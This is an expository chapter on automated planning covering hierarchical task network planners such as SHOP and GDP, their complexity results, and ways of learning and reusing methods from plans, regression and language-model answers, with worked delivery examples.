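In early 2026, researchers still did not know the precise difficulty of planning when every operator has exactly one precondition and one effect. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) studies whether this case is NP-complete. Researchers believe that NP-complete problems are easier than PSPACE-complete ones.

Bylander's results concern the planning problem itself, so they apply equally to planners that search forwards, search backwards or reuse old plans. However, they describe the worst case, and many practical problems are far easier. The delivery problem is easier because trucks and planes always connect places in the same way, but a planner that uses only regression has to derive these connections again for every package.

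## Hierarchical task networks: planning from stored decompositions

A hierarchical task network (HTN) planner stores these connections as methods and looks them up for each package. The idea dates from the mid-1970s and soon dominated practical work on planning. *A Survey on Hierarchical Planning* (Bercher, Alford and Höller, 2019) lists uses in robotics (including the Mars Exploration Rovers), combining web services and generating stories.

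### Tasks and methods

The planners described so far receive a goal, whereas an HTN planner receives tasks. A task is an activity, such as transferring a package from one place to another. It is primitive if a single operator carries it out, and compound if the planner has to break it down. A method describes one way of breaking it down:

method = (task, preconditions, subtasks)

The preconditions state when the method applies, and the subtasks can be primitive or compound. Variables stand for the packages and places, so one method covers every delivery of its kind. The following methods are a simplified version of those in Xu and Muñoz-Avila's planner:

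| Task | Preconditions | Subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| transfer package from x to y | x and y are in different cities, with airports a and b | truck package from x to a; fly package from a to b; truck package from b to y |
| transfer package from x to y | x and y are in the same city | truck package from x to y |
| truck package from x to y | package and truck are at x | load; drive to y; unload |
| truck package from x to y | package is at x, truck is elsewhere in the city | drive to x; load; drive to y; unload |
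| fly package from a to b | package and plane are at a | load; fly to b; unload |
| fly package from a to b | package is at a, plane is at another airport | fly to a; load; fly to b; unload |

*Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (2026) gives a current textbook definition, in which an HTN planning problem has operators, methods, an initial state and a sequence of tasks, but no goal condition. In *Semantics for Hierarchical Task-Network Planning*, Erol, Hendler and Nau (1994) use a house to explain the difference between goals and tasks. Someone who buys a house achieves the goal of having one, but has not performed the task of building one. A round trip to New York is hard to express as a goal because the traveller ends up back at the start.

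### How SHOP plans the delivery

SHOP, the Simple Hierarchical Ordered Planner, dates from 1999, and many later HTN planners follow its algorithm. It keeps a task list, a current state and a plan, which is empty at first. It then repeats these steps:

1. If the task list is empty, return the plan.
2. Otherwise, take the first task on the list.
3. If the task is compound, find a method for it whose preconditions hold in the current state, and replace the task with the method's subtasks. The state and the plan stay the same.
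4. If the task is primitive, check the operator's preconditions, apply the operator to the state, and move the task from the list to the end of the plan.
5. If no method or operator applies, return to the latest choice that has an untried alternative, restore the list, state and plan from that point, and try the alternative.

Suppose again that the trucks and the plane are already in the right places. The run then looks like this:

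| Step | Task list afterwards |
|---|---|
| start | transfer package from post office A to the address in B |
| apply the method for different cities | truck package to airport A; fly package to airport B; truck package to the address |
| apply the first truck method | load truck A; drive to airport A; unload; fly package to airport B; truck package to the address |
| apply three operators | fly package to airport B; truck package to the address |
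| apply the first plane method and three operators | truck package to the address |
| apply the first truck method and three operators | empty |

SHOP used four methods and nine operators and produced the same plan as regression. It never had to choose between methods, because only one applied at each point.

SHOP would have to backtrack if, say, city A had a second airport with a closed runway. The method for different cities leaves the airport as a variable, so SHOP might pick the closed one. It would plan the truck journey there, then fail to plan the flight because no plane can land or take off. It would return to the choice of airport, move the package back to the post office in its model of the world, and try the other airport.

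SHOP plans actions in the order the agent will carry them out, so it always has a complete current state to check preconditions against. Goldman (2009) notes in *A Semantics for HTN Methods* that this lets the planner use an outside program to compute what an action leads to, even if that program cannot work backwards from the result, as regression would require.

### A reason the planner cannot check

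In the regression planner, "package at airport A" became a subgoal because loading the plane required it. SHOP puts "truck package to airport A" on its list because the method for different cities includes it. Whoever wrote the method knew that planes leave only from airports, but the method contains only the list of subtasks. SHOP could trace the subtask back to its parent and then to the top-level task, but the trace wouldn't show how the subtask helps. As Xu and Muñoz-Avila point out, a compound task in standard HTN planning has no meaning beyond the methods that decompose it.

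SHOP does check whether the agent can carry out each action. If the method left out the journey to the airport, planning would fail at the step that loads the plane. But if the method's writer had entered the truck depot in city B as the end of the last leg, SHOP would return a plan that leaves the package at the depot, and it would count the task as done. Goldman makes the same point about SHOP's successor, SHOP2. The soundness of SHOP2 guarantees that the agent can carry out the plan, but not that a method is a good one for its task.

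This lack of explanation can also be useful. Goldman writes that designers can require certain actions "just because I say so". Doctors may know that a treatment is associated with good outcomes without being able to describe its effects well enough for a planner to derive it. An operator may want an aircraft to keep a fuel reserve for emergencies that nobody has modelled. A regression planner would not derive the treatment or the reserve, but an HTN planner includes them because they are in the method.

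Erol and colleagues call tasks "ends by themselves". The phrase describes what counts as a solution and has no bearing on what the planner keeps between runs. Within a single run, tasks are somewhat like terminal values, since the planner has to perform every task on its list whatever the task leads to. But a subtask gets onto the list only through a method for a task already there, so a delivery across town never adds the airport to the list.

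HTN planners also treat unmet conditions differently. Regression turns every unmet precondition into a new subgoal, while a method's preconditions only determine whether the method applies. Erol and colleagues give the example of an agent that wants to be in New York and has no driving licence. If the person writing the methods doesn't want the agent to learn to drive and get a licence, they can make having a licence a condition of the driving method. The planner then rules out driving and looks for another way to travel. It would plan to get a licence only if a method listed this as a subtask.

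### When the purpose is already served

Because the planner has no record of a subtask's purpose, it may plan one that is no longer needed. Suppose the package and truck A are already at airport A when the order for city B arrives. The method for deliveries between different cities still begins with the subtask "truck package from airport A to airport A". The first truck method applies, so SHOP plans to load the package, drive from airport A to airport A and unload it again. If the truck is at the post office instead, SHOP plans to drive it to the airport first. If the truck has broken down, neither truck method applies and SHOP finds no plan, even though the package is already at the airport.

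Similar waste occurs when two tasks share a part. Bercher and colleagues describe someone using an adapter to connect a DVD player and a Blu-ray player to a television with a single input. Each task includes connecting the adapter to the television, so a planner that follows its methods exactly has to plan this connection twice. Some planners therefore allow task sharing, which merges two identical tasks if the methods do not prescribe an order between them.

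### Giving tasks effects

One remedy is to state what a task should achieve. An annotated task has three parts:

annotated task = (task, preconditions, effects)

*ChatHTN* (Muñoz-Avila, 2025) presents a planner that queries ChatGPT for a decomposition whenever it has no suitable method. The planner needs a description of each task's effects because the task's name alone would not make clear what the steps must accomplish. For "truck package from x to y", the effect is that the package is at y. ChatGPT sometimes returns steps that the agent can carry out but that do not produce the intended result.

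The planner catches these mistakes with verifier tasks. A verifier task is a primitive task whose preconditions are the effects of the compound task, and it changes nothing. The planner inserts it directly after the subtasks:

truck package to airport A; fly package to airport B; truck package to the address; *verify that the package is at the address*

If the last leg ended at the depot, the verifier's precondition would be false and the planner would have to backtrack. This check makes the planner sound in a stronger sense than SHOP, because any plan it returns also achieves the stated effects.

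Earlier HTN planners had also attached effects to compound tasks, but some assumed that the effects would occur. According to Erol and colleagues, one of these was NONLIN, the planner in which Tate introduced causal links. The same sequence of actions could then lead to different final states, depending on which task it was meant to accomplish. In Erol and colleagues' version, only primitive tasks change the state, and the planner has to check the effects of all other tasks.

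A verifier checks the result only after the work is done, so the planner also needs a way to skip unnecessary work. Xu and Muñoz-Avila use termination methods, which apply when a task's effects already hold and have a single subtask, to do nothing. With such a method for trucking, a package that starts at airport A goes straight to the plane, even if the truck has broken down.

Termination methods also stop tasks that call themselves. In Xu and Muñoz-Avila's search-and-rescue domain, a drone brings survivors to a safe haven. The task of checking a location for survivors decomposes into rescuing one survivor and then checking the location again. The termination method ends the repetition once nobody is left there. Goldman gives a similar method for getting an aircraft airborne. It does nothing if the aircraft is already flying, and otherwise uses a vertical take-off for a helicopter or a runway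 take-off for a fixed-wing aircraft.

### Decomposing goals

Shivashankar, Kuter and colleagues (2012), in *A Hierarchical Goal-Based Formalism and Algorithm for Single-Agent Planning*, replace tasks with goals altogether. In a hierarchical goal network (HGN), a method lists conditions to achieve one after another. For a delivery between cities, they are:

package at airport A; package at airport B; package at the address

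Their planner, GDP (Goal Decomposition Planner), processes the first goal on its list. If the goal is already true, GDP removes it. Otherwise it searches for an action or method that applies in the current state and is relevant, meaning it makes at least part of the goal true and no part false. If it chooses an action, GDP adds it to the plan and updates the state. If it chooses a method, GDP puts the method's subgoals in front of the goal and keeps the goal on the list.

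This makes both kinds of extra task unnecessary. GDP skips a package's journey to the airport if the package is already there, because a goal that is met needs no plan. It also returns to the original goal after working through the subgoals, so it detects when the method has failed to achieve that goal. Shivashankar and colleagues prove that every plan GDP finds also solves the corresponding classical problem.

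Goals and tasks are easy to confuse when a problem has several goals. One mistake is to translate "achieve g₁ and g₂" into a task for g₁ followed by a task for g₂. In Sussman's block problem, the planner would first put red on green, then take it off to put green on blue. It would have performed both tasks, but only one goal would be true at the end. SHOP was disqualified from the 2000 International Planning Competition after a faulty translation from goals to tasks led it to return an incorrect answer.

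Shivashankar and colleagues compared GDP with SHOP2 in five domains, giving both planners essentially the same planning advice. GDP was about as fast as SHOP2, and its domain descriptions had 1,120 symbols in total, compared with 2,138 for SHOP2. GDP needed the longer description only in the Tower of Hanoi domain. SHOP2's descriptions were longer overall partly because recursive HTN methods need a separate case for when there is nothing left to do. The position of these cases also matters, and SHOP2 solved none of the problems when the experimenters shuffled its methods.

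Some tasks are harder to express as goals. If the goal is to be at home, an agent already there has nothing to do, so GDP would not plan a round trip. A designer can get around this by adding an artificial fact that means "round trip completed" and making it the goal. Shivashankar and colleagues use such facts to prove that goal networks are as expressive as HTNs whose tasks are in a fixed order.

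Effects and goals specify what a subtask should achieve, but not why the parent task needs it. Suppose someone builds a road between the two cities and updates the driving operator so that trucks can use it. A regression planner can now find a plan of three actions: load, drive and unload. SHOP still plans the flight, because its only method for different cities includes a flight. A termination method does not help because the package is not yet at the airport, and the verifier's check passes once the package has arrived. GDP also plans the flight, because at the start no action is relevant to the goal and only the method for different cities applies.

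### More expressive than STRIPS

Erol, Hendler and Nau (1994), in *Complexity Results for HTN Planning*, prove that HTN planning is strictly more expressive than STRIPS-style planning. Every STRIPS problem has an HTN version with the same plans, but some HTN problems have no STRIPS version. This contradicts the view of some researchers that HTNs were merely an "efficiency hack", a way of advising a STRIPS-style planner about which operators to try.

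The translation from STRIPS uses one compound task, which can decompose into any operator followed by the same task again, or into an action that does nothing. This task can produce any executable sequence of operators, and a constraint requires the goals to hold at the end.

The other direction fails because methods can impose a pattern on the plan. For example, suppose two actions, *a* and *b*, are always possible and change nothing, and a task S has two methods, one with the subtasks *a*, S, *b* and one with the subtasks *a*, *b*. The plans for S are *ab*, *aabb*, *aaabbb* and so on, always with equal numbers of *a*s and *b*s. A STRIPS problem has a finite number of states, and whether a sequence of possible actions is a plan depends only on the state it leads to. A long enough run of *a*s must therefore reach some state twice. Any number of *b*s that completes a plan after the first visit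 would also complete one after the second, so some plans would have unequal numbers of *a*s and *b*s.

Erol and colleagues compare the difference between STRIPS and HTN planning to the difference between regular and context-free languages. The plans for a STRIPS problem form a regular language, which a machine with finitely many states can recognise. HTN methods work like the rules of a context-free grammar, and compound tasks are the symbols that the rules expand.

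The formal objection to this result is that no real computer has unlimited memory. In practice, both approaches can solve every problem that a Turing machine with a finite tape can solve. They are equally expressive by this definition because a task list of limited length has only finitely many possible contents, which a STRIPS problem can represent with ordinary facts. Bercher and colleagues describe planners that rely on this representation. These planners limit how deeply tasks may decompose, translate the limited problem into a classical one, and raise the limit if they find no plan.

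The objection is correct for a fixed memory limit, but the two approaches still aren't equally convenient. The STRIPS version of an HTN problem can be exponentially larger, and without a limit on the task list there may be no finite STRIPS version.

### What the extra power costs

Whether a STRIPS plan exists is always decidable. The number of states is finite and the shortest plan never visits a state twice, so an algorithm has to examine only finitely many plans. This argument fails for HTN planning because a task can require the agent to pass through the same state repeatedly, as in the pattern of *a*s and *b*s.

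Erol and colleagues prove that HTN planning is undecidable in general by encoding two context-free grammars as tasks. The first task produces one letter at a time, and the second must match each letter before the first can continue. A plan exists exactly when the two grammars have a word in common, and no algorithm can decide this for every pair of grammars. HTN planning is still semi-decidable, so a systematic search eventually finds a plan if there is one, but may run forever if there is none.

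The proof needs two tasks that take turns and can call themselves without limit, so restrictions on order or recursion can make the problem decidable. Alford, Bercher and Aha (2015), in *Tight Bounds for HTN Planning*, determine the exact complexity class for different combinations:

| Recursion in the methods | Order of the tasks | Without variables | With variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | total | PSPACE | EXPSPACE |
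| none | partial | NEXPTIME | 2-NEXPTIME |
| only through the last subtask | total | PSPACE | EXPSPACE |
| only through the last subtask | partial | EXPSPACE | 2-EXPSPACE |
| unrestricted | total | EXPTIME | 2-EXPTIME |
| unrestricted | partial | semi-decidable | semi-decidable |

EXPTIME and EXPSPACE allow time and memory that grow exponentially with the size of the problem. NEXPTIME contains problems for which an algorithm can guess a solution and check it in exponential time, and the prefix "2-" means doubly exponential. Total order means that the methods and the initial task list fix the order of all tasks, as in SHOP. The delivery methods above are not recursive, while the search-and-rescue methods call themselves only through their last subtask. If the tasks in the methods contain only variables, not particular objects, some entries in the last column drop to easier classes. For example,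 planning with partially ordered methods without recursion drops from 2-NEXPTIME to NEXPTIME.

Letting the planner insert actions that no method has introduced also makes planning decidable. According to Bercher and colleagues, recursion then no longer affects which plans are possible, because the planner can insert the actions that the recursive methods would have supplied. This also removes some control over the plan. In their home cinema example, the planner could insert an action that unplugs a cable the methods need.

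Total order makes planning easier, but it can lead to longer plans. Suppose two packages have to go from the same post office to the same address. SHOP finishes the first delivery in nine actions before it starts the second. All three vehicles then have to go back, so the second delivery takes twelve. A planner that could interleave the two tasks would load both packages onto each vehicle before moving it, and would need 15 actions instead of 21.

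Interleaving can also make plans worse. Goldman describes a method for photographing a location with an autonomous vehicle. It works reliably with one target, but with two the vehicle may move towards one, then towards the other, and then back again. Goldman solves this by protecting the vehicle's position while it approaches a target, so that the other task cannot move the vehicle but can still do things such as send data.

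*I Always Told My Mom That Order Is Overrated*, by Lauer, Zhang and colleagues, studies HTN planning without ordering constraints. It shows that deciding whether a plan exists is then in PSPACE, easier than the EXPTIME result for total order, and that the formalism can still express problems that STRIPS cannot. A delivery would not need ordering constraints, because the operators' preconditions already determine the order of its three legs.

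## How methods are learned and stored

People must write an HTN planner's methods, or the planner must learn them. Most learning programs start from a plan that worked and store it in a form that fits other problems. Working out which details of the plan matter is the difficult part. A plan that used one truck to take a package to airport A should also work for other packages and trucks, but not for a truck in the wrong city.

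### Triangle tables

The 1971 version of STRIPS solved every problem from scratch. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) extended it in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* so that it could store finished plans and reuse them. They called a stored plan a macro-operator because STRIPS can treat it as a single action.

STRIPS keeps each macro-operator in a triangle table, which shows what each action contributes to the later ones. For a plan that loads a package at x, drives it to y and unloads it, the table looks like this (without fixed facts, such as which city a place is in):

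| | Needed from the start | Added by loading | Added by driving | Added by unloading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before loading | package at x; truck at x | | | |
| Before driving | truck at x | package in truck | | |
| Before unloading | | package in truck | truck at y | |
| After unloading | | | truck at y | package at y |

Each fact stays in its column until a later action makes it false, so "package in truck" is missing from the last row. The first column contains the preconditions of the whole macro-operator. Regressing "package at y" through the three actions gives the same two facts.

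STRIPS also marks the facts that each action needs, which lets it use part of a plan. If the goal is only to get the truck to y, STRIPS drops unloading, and then loading as well, because driving does not need the package to be in the truck. This leaves a plan with one action, driving. The robot also uses the table to track a plan while carrying it out.

### Replacing objects with variables

Replacing every object with a variable can make a stored plan too narrow or too broad. Fikes and colleagues use the example of a robot that goes from room 1 into room 2 and pushes a box back into room 1. If both mentions of room 1 become the same variable, the stored plan is too narrow, because the robot could also push the box into a third room. But if the robot had a pushing action that only worked from room 2 into room 1, a plan with a variable in place of room 2 would be too broad.

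STRIPS therefore begins with an overly general version, in which it gives every mention of an object in the first column its own variable. It then repeats the proofs that each action's preconditions hold. Wherever a proof requires two variables to stand for the same object, STRIPS merges them, and wherever it requires a particular object, STRIPS puts that object back. In the example, the room the robot enters must be the room with the box, but the robot's first room and the box's last room can differ.

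A general plan can still contain a hidden contradiction. Suppose a plan uses variables to stand for two boxes, and pushes one to the window and the other to the door. If both variables stood for the same box, the plan's predicted result would put that box in two places at once. STRIPS avoids this by adding the condition that the first box remains at the window only if the two boxes are different.

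Fikes and colleagues ran STRIPS on a series of five problems, with and without macro-operators. The third problem took about seven minutes without them and six and a half with. The fourth, which involved pushing three boxes together, took 14 minutes without them and less than five with. The fifth needed 11 actions, and STRIPS could solve it only with macro-operators. In another series of eight problems, STRIPS eventually produced a plan of 19 actions.

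### Learning from explanations

In 1986 Tom Mitchell and colleagues described a general technique for this kind of learning, called explanation-based generalization. The program has a theory of its domain, such as a set of operator descriptions, and an example, such as a plan that worked. It uses the theory to prove why the example worked, keeps only the facts used in the proof, and replaces objects with variables as far as the proof allows. One example can be enough, because irrelevant details such as the colour of the truck never appear in the proof. Minton and Carbonell, in *Strategies for Learning Search Control Rules*, describe a planner, PRODIGY, that also learns from failures and from interfering goals. For example, if a planned flight fails because the runway is closed, the planner can use the explanation to form a rule against choosing airports with closed runways.

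HTN-MAKER, which Chad Hogg, Héctor Muñoz-Avila and Ugur Kuter presented in 2008, applies similar reasoning to whole hierarchies of methods. It takes example plans and annotated tasks, and looks for stretches of a plan that accomplish one of the tasks. In the delivery plan, the first three actions accomplish "truck package to airport A". Regressing the task's effects through those actions gives the preconditions of a new method. HTN-MAKER learns from short stretches first so that it can use the resulting methods as subtasks in longer ones. After learning methods for the three legs, it can learn a method for the whole delivery with those legs as subtasks. The methods contain no numbers, although a 2010 extension added values learned from experience.

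### Learning from a language model's answers

HTN-MAKER learns from finished plans, whereas Xu and Muñoz-Avila's 2025 planner learns while it is planning. Their planner builds on ChatHTN, which queries ChatGPT. Each query takes several seconds and costs money, while applying a stored method takes a few hundred nanoseconds. Without the learner, ChatHTN has to query again when the same kind of task comes up with a different package.

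Suppose the planner has no method for trucking a package from post office A to airport A, where the truck and the package are both at the post office. It then takes these steps:

1. ChatGPT proposes a sequence of actions: load, drive, unload.
2. The planner applies the three operators to its model of the world, and the verifier task checks that the package is at airport A.
3. The planner regresses this effect through the actions to find out when they would work again.
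4. It replaces the objects with variables and stores the result as a method.

The standard rule for regressing a goal set g through a sequence of actions a₁ to aₘ is:

Reg([ ], g) = g

Reg([aᵢ, …, aₘ], g) = (Reg([aᵢ₊₁, …, aₘ], g) − add(aᵢ)) ∪ pre(aᵢ)

The first line covers an empty sequence. The second applies the one-step regression formula to each action, from last to first. For load, drive and unload, the remaining conditions are that the package and the truck are both at x, as in the first column of the triangle table. The stored method therefore applies to any package in the same place as a truck, provided the destination is in the same city.

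The formula printed in the paper stops too early. It returns the task's effects unchanged when it reaches the last action, unloading, so it never regresses them through that action. The method would then require the package to be at both x and y before the journey begins, which is impossible if they are different places. This is probably a misprint, since the learned methods worked in the experiments.

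Xu and Muñoz-Avila tested the learner in two domains, logistics and search and rescue. They wrote a complete set of methods for each, generated ten random problems, and removed one method at a time. For each missing method, they ran every problem three times using GPT-4-turbo. With the learner, the planner made fewer queries and solved as many problems, and sometimes more. Reusing a verified method avoided the risk of getting a wrong answer from a new query.

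Success rates were low when the method for the top-level task was missing, because ChatGPT then had to write a long plan in one go. GPT-4-turbo was already an old model by then, so its errors don't show what current language models can do. The experiment also tested reuse only within a single problem, because the planner deleted its learned methods after each problem. Each logistics problem had five deliveries, so there was some room for reuse.

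The learner itself can only produce methods that are fixed lists of actions. If ChatGPT solves a case with two survivors at a location, the planner learns a method for rescuing exactly two. With three survivors, it has to query ChatGPT again, whereas the hand-written method calls itself until no survivors are left to rescue. A method learned from a complete delivery between cities would list nine actions without dividing them into three legs, so the planner could not reuse the truck journey in a delivery across town.

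### Starting with easier tasks

In Xu and Muñoz-Avila's later curriculum study, the language model can also propose compound tasks, which allows hierarchies and, in principle, recursive methods. The planner begins with the operators and task descriptions but no methods. If it learns only while solving test problems, its first query is about the whole problem. A curriculum lets it learn the smaller tasks first.

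To create a curriculum, the program gives the language model a small problem and asks for a plan, together with a list of which actions carry out which task. It checks the plan by applying the operators. Each task in the plan then becomes an exercise that starts from the state the plan had reached when the task began. One delivery between cities provides four exercises:

1. Truck the package to airport A, from the initial state.
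2. Fly it to airport B, from the state after three actions.
3. Truck it to the address, from the state after six actions.
4. Make the whole delivery, from the initial state.

By the last exercise, the planner already has methods for all three legs.

The study compares this automatic curriculum with one designed by a human expert and with no curriculum. It uses four domains: logistics, search and rescue, a factory domain from a planning competition, and Mystery, which is the logistics domain with random words in place of its usual vocabulary. The training problems averaged 32 to 54 facts per state, while the largest test problems had 608 to 2,082.

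Without a curriculum, the planner handled logistics and search and rescue, but it failed on the medium and large problems in the factory domain and Mystery because it exceeded its limit of 30 queries. The language model sometimes suggested a step that looked reasonable but led to a dead end much later. The planner could not identify which step had caused the dead end, so it had to backtrack one step at a time, making new queries as it went. Mystery has the same logic as the logistics domain, so familiar words had evidently helped the language model in logistics.

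The planner needed no queries on any test problem after training on the expert's curriculum. It learned most of the necessary methods from the automatic curriculum and the rest during the tests. Xu and Muñoz-Avila count the tokens used, which are the word fragments that a language model processes, and report the totals only in a chart. In the two simpler domains, the automatic curriculum used more tokens overall than having no curriculum, because training used so many. In the two harder domains, it used about as many tokens as having no curriculum, or fewer, on small test problems. A curriculum is therefore worthwhile mainly where learning during the test is likely to fail, or where the planner will reuse the methods many times.

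### Moose: rules from regression

Regression can also produce rules that solve new problems without search. *Satisficing and Optimal Generalised Planning via Goal Regression (Extended Version)* (Chen, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025; AAAI 2026) presents Moose, a planner that learns such rules from small training problems.

Moose takes the goals of a training problem one at a time and finds a shortest plan for each. It then regresses the goal through the plan and stores a rule after every step back, with variables in place of objects. From a truck delivery within a city, it would learn these rules:

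| Number | Current state | Goal not yet achieved | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | package in truck; truck at y | package at y | unload |
| 2 | package in truck; truck at x | package at y | drive to y; unload |
| 3 | package at x; truck at x | package at y | load; drive to y; unload |
| 4 | package at x; truck at z | package at y | drive to x; load; drive to y; unload |

On a new problem, Moose repeatedly carries out the lowest-numbered rule that matches the current state and an unachieved goal, until all the goals are true. In a blog post with the same title as the 1972 paper, *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, Chen traces the approach back to triangle tables. Each rule corresponds to the part of a plan from one action to the end.

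Each number in the first column is a cost-to-go, the number of actions from the rule's conditions to its goal. Moose keeps these numbers from one problem to the next, somewhat like the value table in the first section, but a rule applies only if its goal is among the current, unachieved goals. If the customer cancels the order, none of the four rules matches and the truck stays where it is. Moose would therefore pass a devaluation test despite storing these numbers.

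Chen and colleagues compared Moose with leading planners, giving each 30 minutes per problem. One of them was LAMA, which looks for any valid plan, and another was SymK, which looks for a shortest one. For shortest plans, Moose doesn't follow its rules directly but uses them to restrict SymK's search. The table shows how many problems each planner solved, with Moose's results averaged over up to five training runs:

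| Task | Problems | Moose | Best planner without learned rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| any plan | 720 | 719.6 | 558 (LAMA) |
| any plan, with numerical quantities | 360 | 360 | 262 (ENHSP) |
| shortest plan | 240 | 183 | 154 (SymK) |

A program that learns sketches, which are rules for splitting a problem into easier parts, solved at most 283 of the 720 problems with any one setting. The rules Moose learned worked on much larger problems than the ones it trained on. In logistics, it trained on problems with five packages and three cities, then solved problems with up to 108 packages and 64 cities. Three of the five training runs solved every logistics problem, and the other two missed one each.

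The test domains suited this approach because finding some plan is easy in all of them, though finding the shortest is hard. Chen and colleagues also removed route-finding from three of them because Moose cannot yet learn rules for it. Moose works on goals one at a time, which can fail if achieving one undoes another. To see how often this happens, Chen and colleagues tried achieving goals separately, in random order, on a wide range of older benchmark problems. This gave a valid plan for 590 of the 1,184 problems on which the procedure finished. It worked on all 58 such logistics problems but on none of the 35 block-stacking problems, where goals interfere as they do in Sussman's anomaly. Working on goals separately can also make plans longer than necessary. LAMA found better plans than Moose in three of the eight domains, including logistics, probably because Moose delivers packages one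 after another.

### The utility problem

Stored rules can also slow a planner down. The planner has to test whether a rule applies, and this takes time even if it doesn't. Researchers call this the utility problem. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987), in *Acquiring effective search control rules*, state the condition that a rule has to meet, which is that using it must save more time in total than testing it costs. They therefore made PRODIGY selective about what it learns. Minton (1988), in *Quantitative Results Concerning The Utility Of Explanation-Based Learning*, describes a version that estimates the costs and benefits of each rule:

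utility of a rule = (average time saved when it applies × how often it applies) − average time to test it

Suppose a rule saves 200 milliseconds whenever it applies, but applies in only one test out of 20. If each test takes 15 milliseconds, the rule's utility is 200 × 0.05 − 15, or −5 milliseconds per test. The planner is faster without this rule, even though the rule is correct.

Soar, a program intended as a basis for general intelligence, learns by storing the results of its problem solving as rules called chunks. Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom (1990), in *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness*, found that chunks reduced the number of steps Soar needed but sometimes greatly increased its running time, because even a single chunk can take a long time to test. For example, Soar might find a ten-step route through a large grid and store a general rule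 for finding routes of that length. To test the rule, it may have to examine every sequence of ten moves from the starting point. With four possible moves at each step, that makes 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, sequences, even if Soar originally found the route with hardly any search. Tambe and colleagues suggest restricting the form of chunks so that testing them takes limited effort, which makes the chunks less general.

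*Why PRODIGY/EBL Works* examines when learning from explanations speeds up a planner, and attributes PRODIGY's success to explanations that are not recursive. A recursive explanation can repeat the same reasoning for every package, so the rule it produces gets longer with each additional package. Longer rules take more time to test and fit fewer problems, much like the method for rescuing exactly two survivors.

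Fikes and colleagues warned in 1972 that a planner that keeps all its old plans could end up with too many to handle. STRIPS deletes any macro-operator that a larger one contains, and after the series of five problems only two were left. The researchers also suggested discarding macro-operators that STRIPS rarely used, but they did not try this. Moose has a similar trade-off. When Chen and colleagues had it learn from combinations of goals as well as single ones, its plans improved in seven of the eight domains, but it had more rules to check and took longer to apply them.

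### Which numbers the learners keep

| Program | What it stores | Numbers attached |
|---|---|---|
| STRIPS with macro-operators | generalised plans in triangle tables | none for worth |
| HTN-MAKER in its 2008 form | methods | none |
| Xu and Muñoz-Avila's planners | methods | none |
| Soar in 1990 | chunks | none for worth |
| Moose | rules with conditions, goals and actions | the number of actions to the goal |
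| PRODIGY | rules for guiding search | estimated time saved and spent |

None of these programs stores a value for having the package at the airport. PRODIGY's estimates come closest, because they measure how useful each rule was on past problems, in computing time, and influence later planning. But a useful rule does not give PRODIGY a new goal. If the company stops sending packages by air, PRODIGY may keep testing rules about airports that no longer save any time. It then takes longer to plan a delivery across town, but the rules do not add a goal of getting the package to the airport.

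## Why stored decompositions can make search affordable

Testing stored rules takes time, so a planner gains from them only if they save enough search. Suppose a planner has ten choices at every step and the shortest plan takes twelve steps. A blind search faces 10¹², or a trillion, sequences of that length. Now suppose the planner has stored four subgoals, each three steps from the one before, with the top-level goal as the last. It then faces four small searches of 10³ sequences each, or 4,000 in all. For b choices per step and a plan of d steps in n equal parts, the numbers of sequences are:

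without subgoals: b^d

with subgoals: n × b^(d/n)

The saving depends on the subgoals lying on a route to the goal and on the planner taking them in a workable order, without ever having to undo one. It also depends on their spacing. If the first subgoal is nine steps away and the other three follow one step apart, the first search alone covers a billion sequences.

Decomposition also saves less search if the planner has to choose each intermediate subgoal from several candidates. One three-step search can find all the candidates for the next subgoal, but the planner then has to search onwards from each of them. If it discovers a wrong choice only at the end, five candidates per subgoal lead to 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 searches, or 156,000 sequences. Ten candidates per subgoal lead to 1.1 million sequences, and a thousand, one for every three-step sequence, bring the total back to about a trillion.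 But if one further search is enough to expose a wrong subgoal, five candidates per subgoal require at most 16 searches. The preconditions of a stored method help in the same way, by ruling out candidates before the search begins.

### Subgoals that have to be undone

In Rubik's Cube, the obvious subgoals are to put the small cubes in place one after another. Korf (1985), in *Macro-Operators*, uses the puzzle to show what happens when subgoals are not serializable. Once some small cubes are in place, the player generally has to move them to place the others, and every published solution Korf knew of did this. Blind search is hopeless because the cube has about 4 × 10¹⁹ states. A computer making a million twists per second would need 700,000 years on average to find a solution.

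Korf tested whether the number of correctly placed pieces could guide a planner. He used a cube with two pieces along each edge, whose 3,674,160 states are few enough for a computer to work out every state's exact distance from the solution. The average distance is 8.76 twists and the greatest is 11. He tried four ways of scoring progress, including a count of the pieces in the right position and orientation. None of the scores went up as the cube got closer to being solved, and states that scored almost as well as the solved cube were further from it than the average state.

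Korf stores macros, which are sequences of twists that may disturb the finished pieces but restore them by the end, with one more piece in place. The program keeps them in a table with a column for each subgoal. The table is small because its size is the sum of the column sizes, whereas the number of states is their product. On the smaller cube, one corner can serve as a fixed reference. The next piece can then be in any of seven positions and three orientations, which makes 21 cases. The following pieces have 18, 15, 12, 9 and 6 cases, and the last piece has one. Multiplying these numbers gives the 3,674,160 states, but adding them gives 82, so a table of about 80 macros can solve the cube from any state. Solutions can be longer than necessary, by up to a factor equal to the number of subgoals.

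Sometimes a planner can avoid interference between subgoals by choosing different ones. Korf points out that block-stacking goals interfere only because of how people usually state them. In Sussman's problem, a planner that first makes sure the blue block is on the table can then put green on blue and red on green without undoing anything.

### Width

Even with good subgoals, the planner has to search for a way from each one to the next. Lipovetzky and Geffner, in *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems*, introduce a measure of how hard such a search is, called width, and a search procedure to go with it, called IW(k). The procedure is a breadth-first search, which examines states in order of their distance from the start, but it drops most of the states it meets:

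1. Put the initial state in a queue.
2. Take the next state from the queue. If the goal is true in it, return the path to it.
3. Check whether the state contains a combination of at most k facts that no earlier state contained. If it does, add all its successors to the queue. If not, drop it.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the queue is empty.

If a problem has N possible facts, IW(k) expands (generates successors for) at most Nᵏ states. With 100 facts, IW(1) expands at most 100 states and IW(2) at most 10,000, out of as many as 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰). The procedure uses the goal only to decide when to stop. It doesn't estimate how good a state is, and whether a state counts as new depends only on what the current search has already seen.

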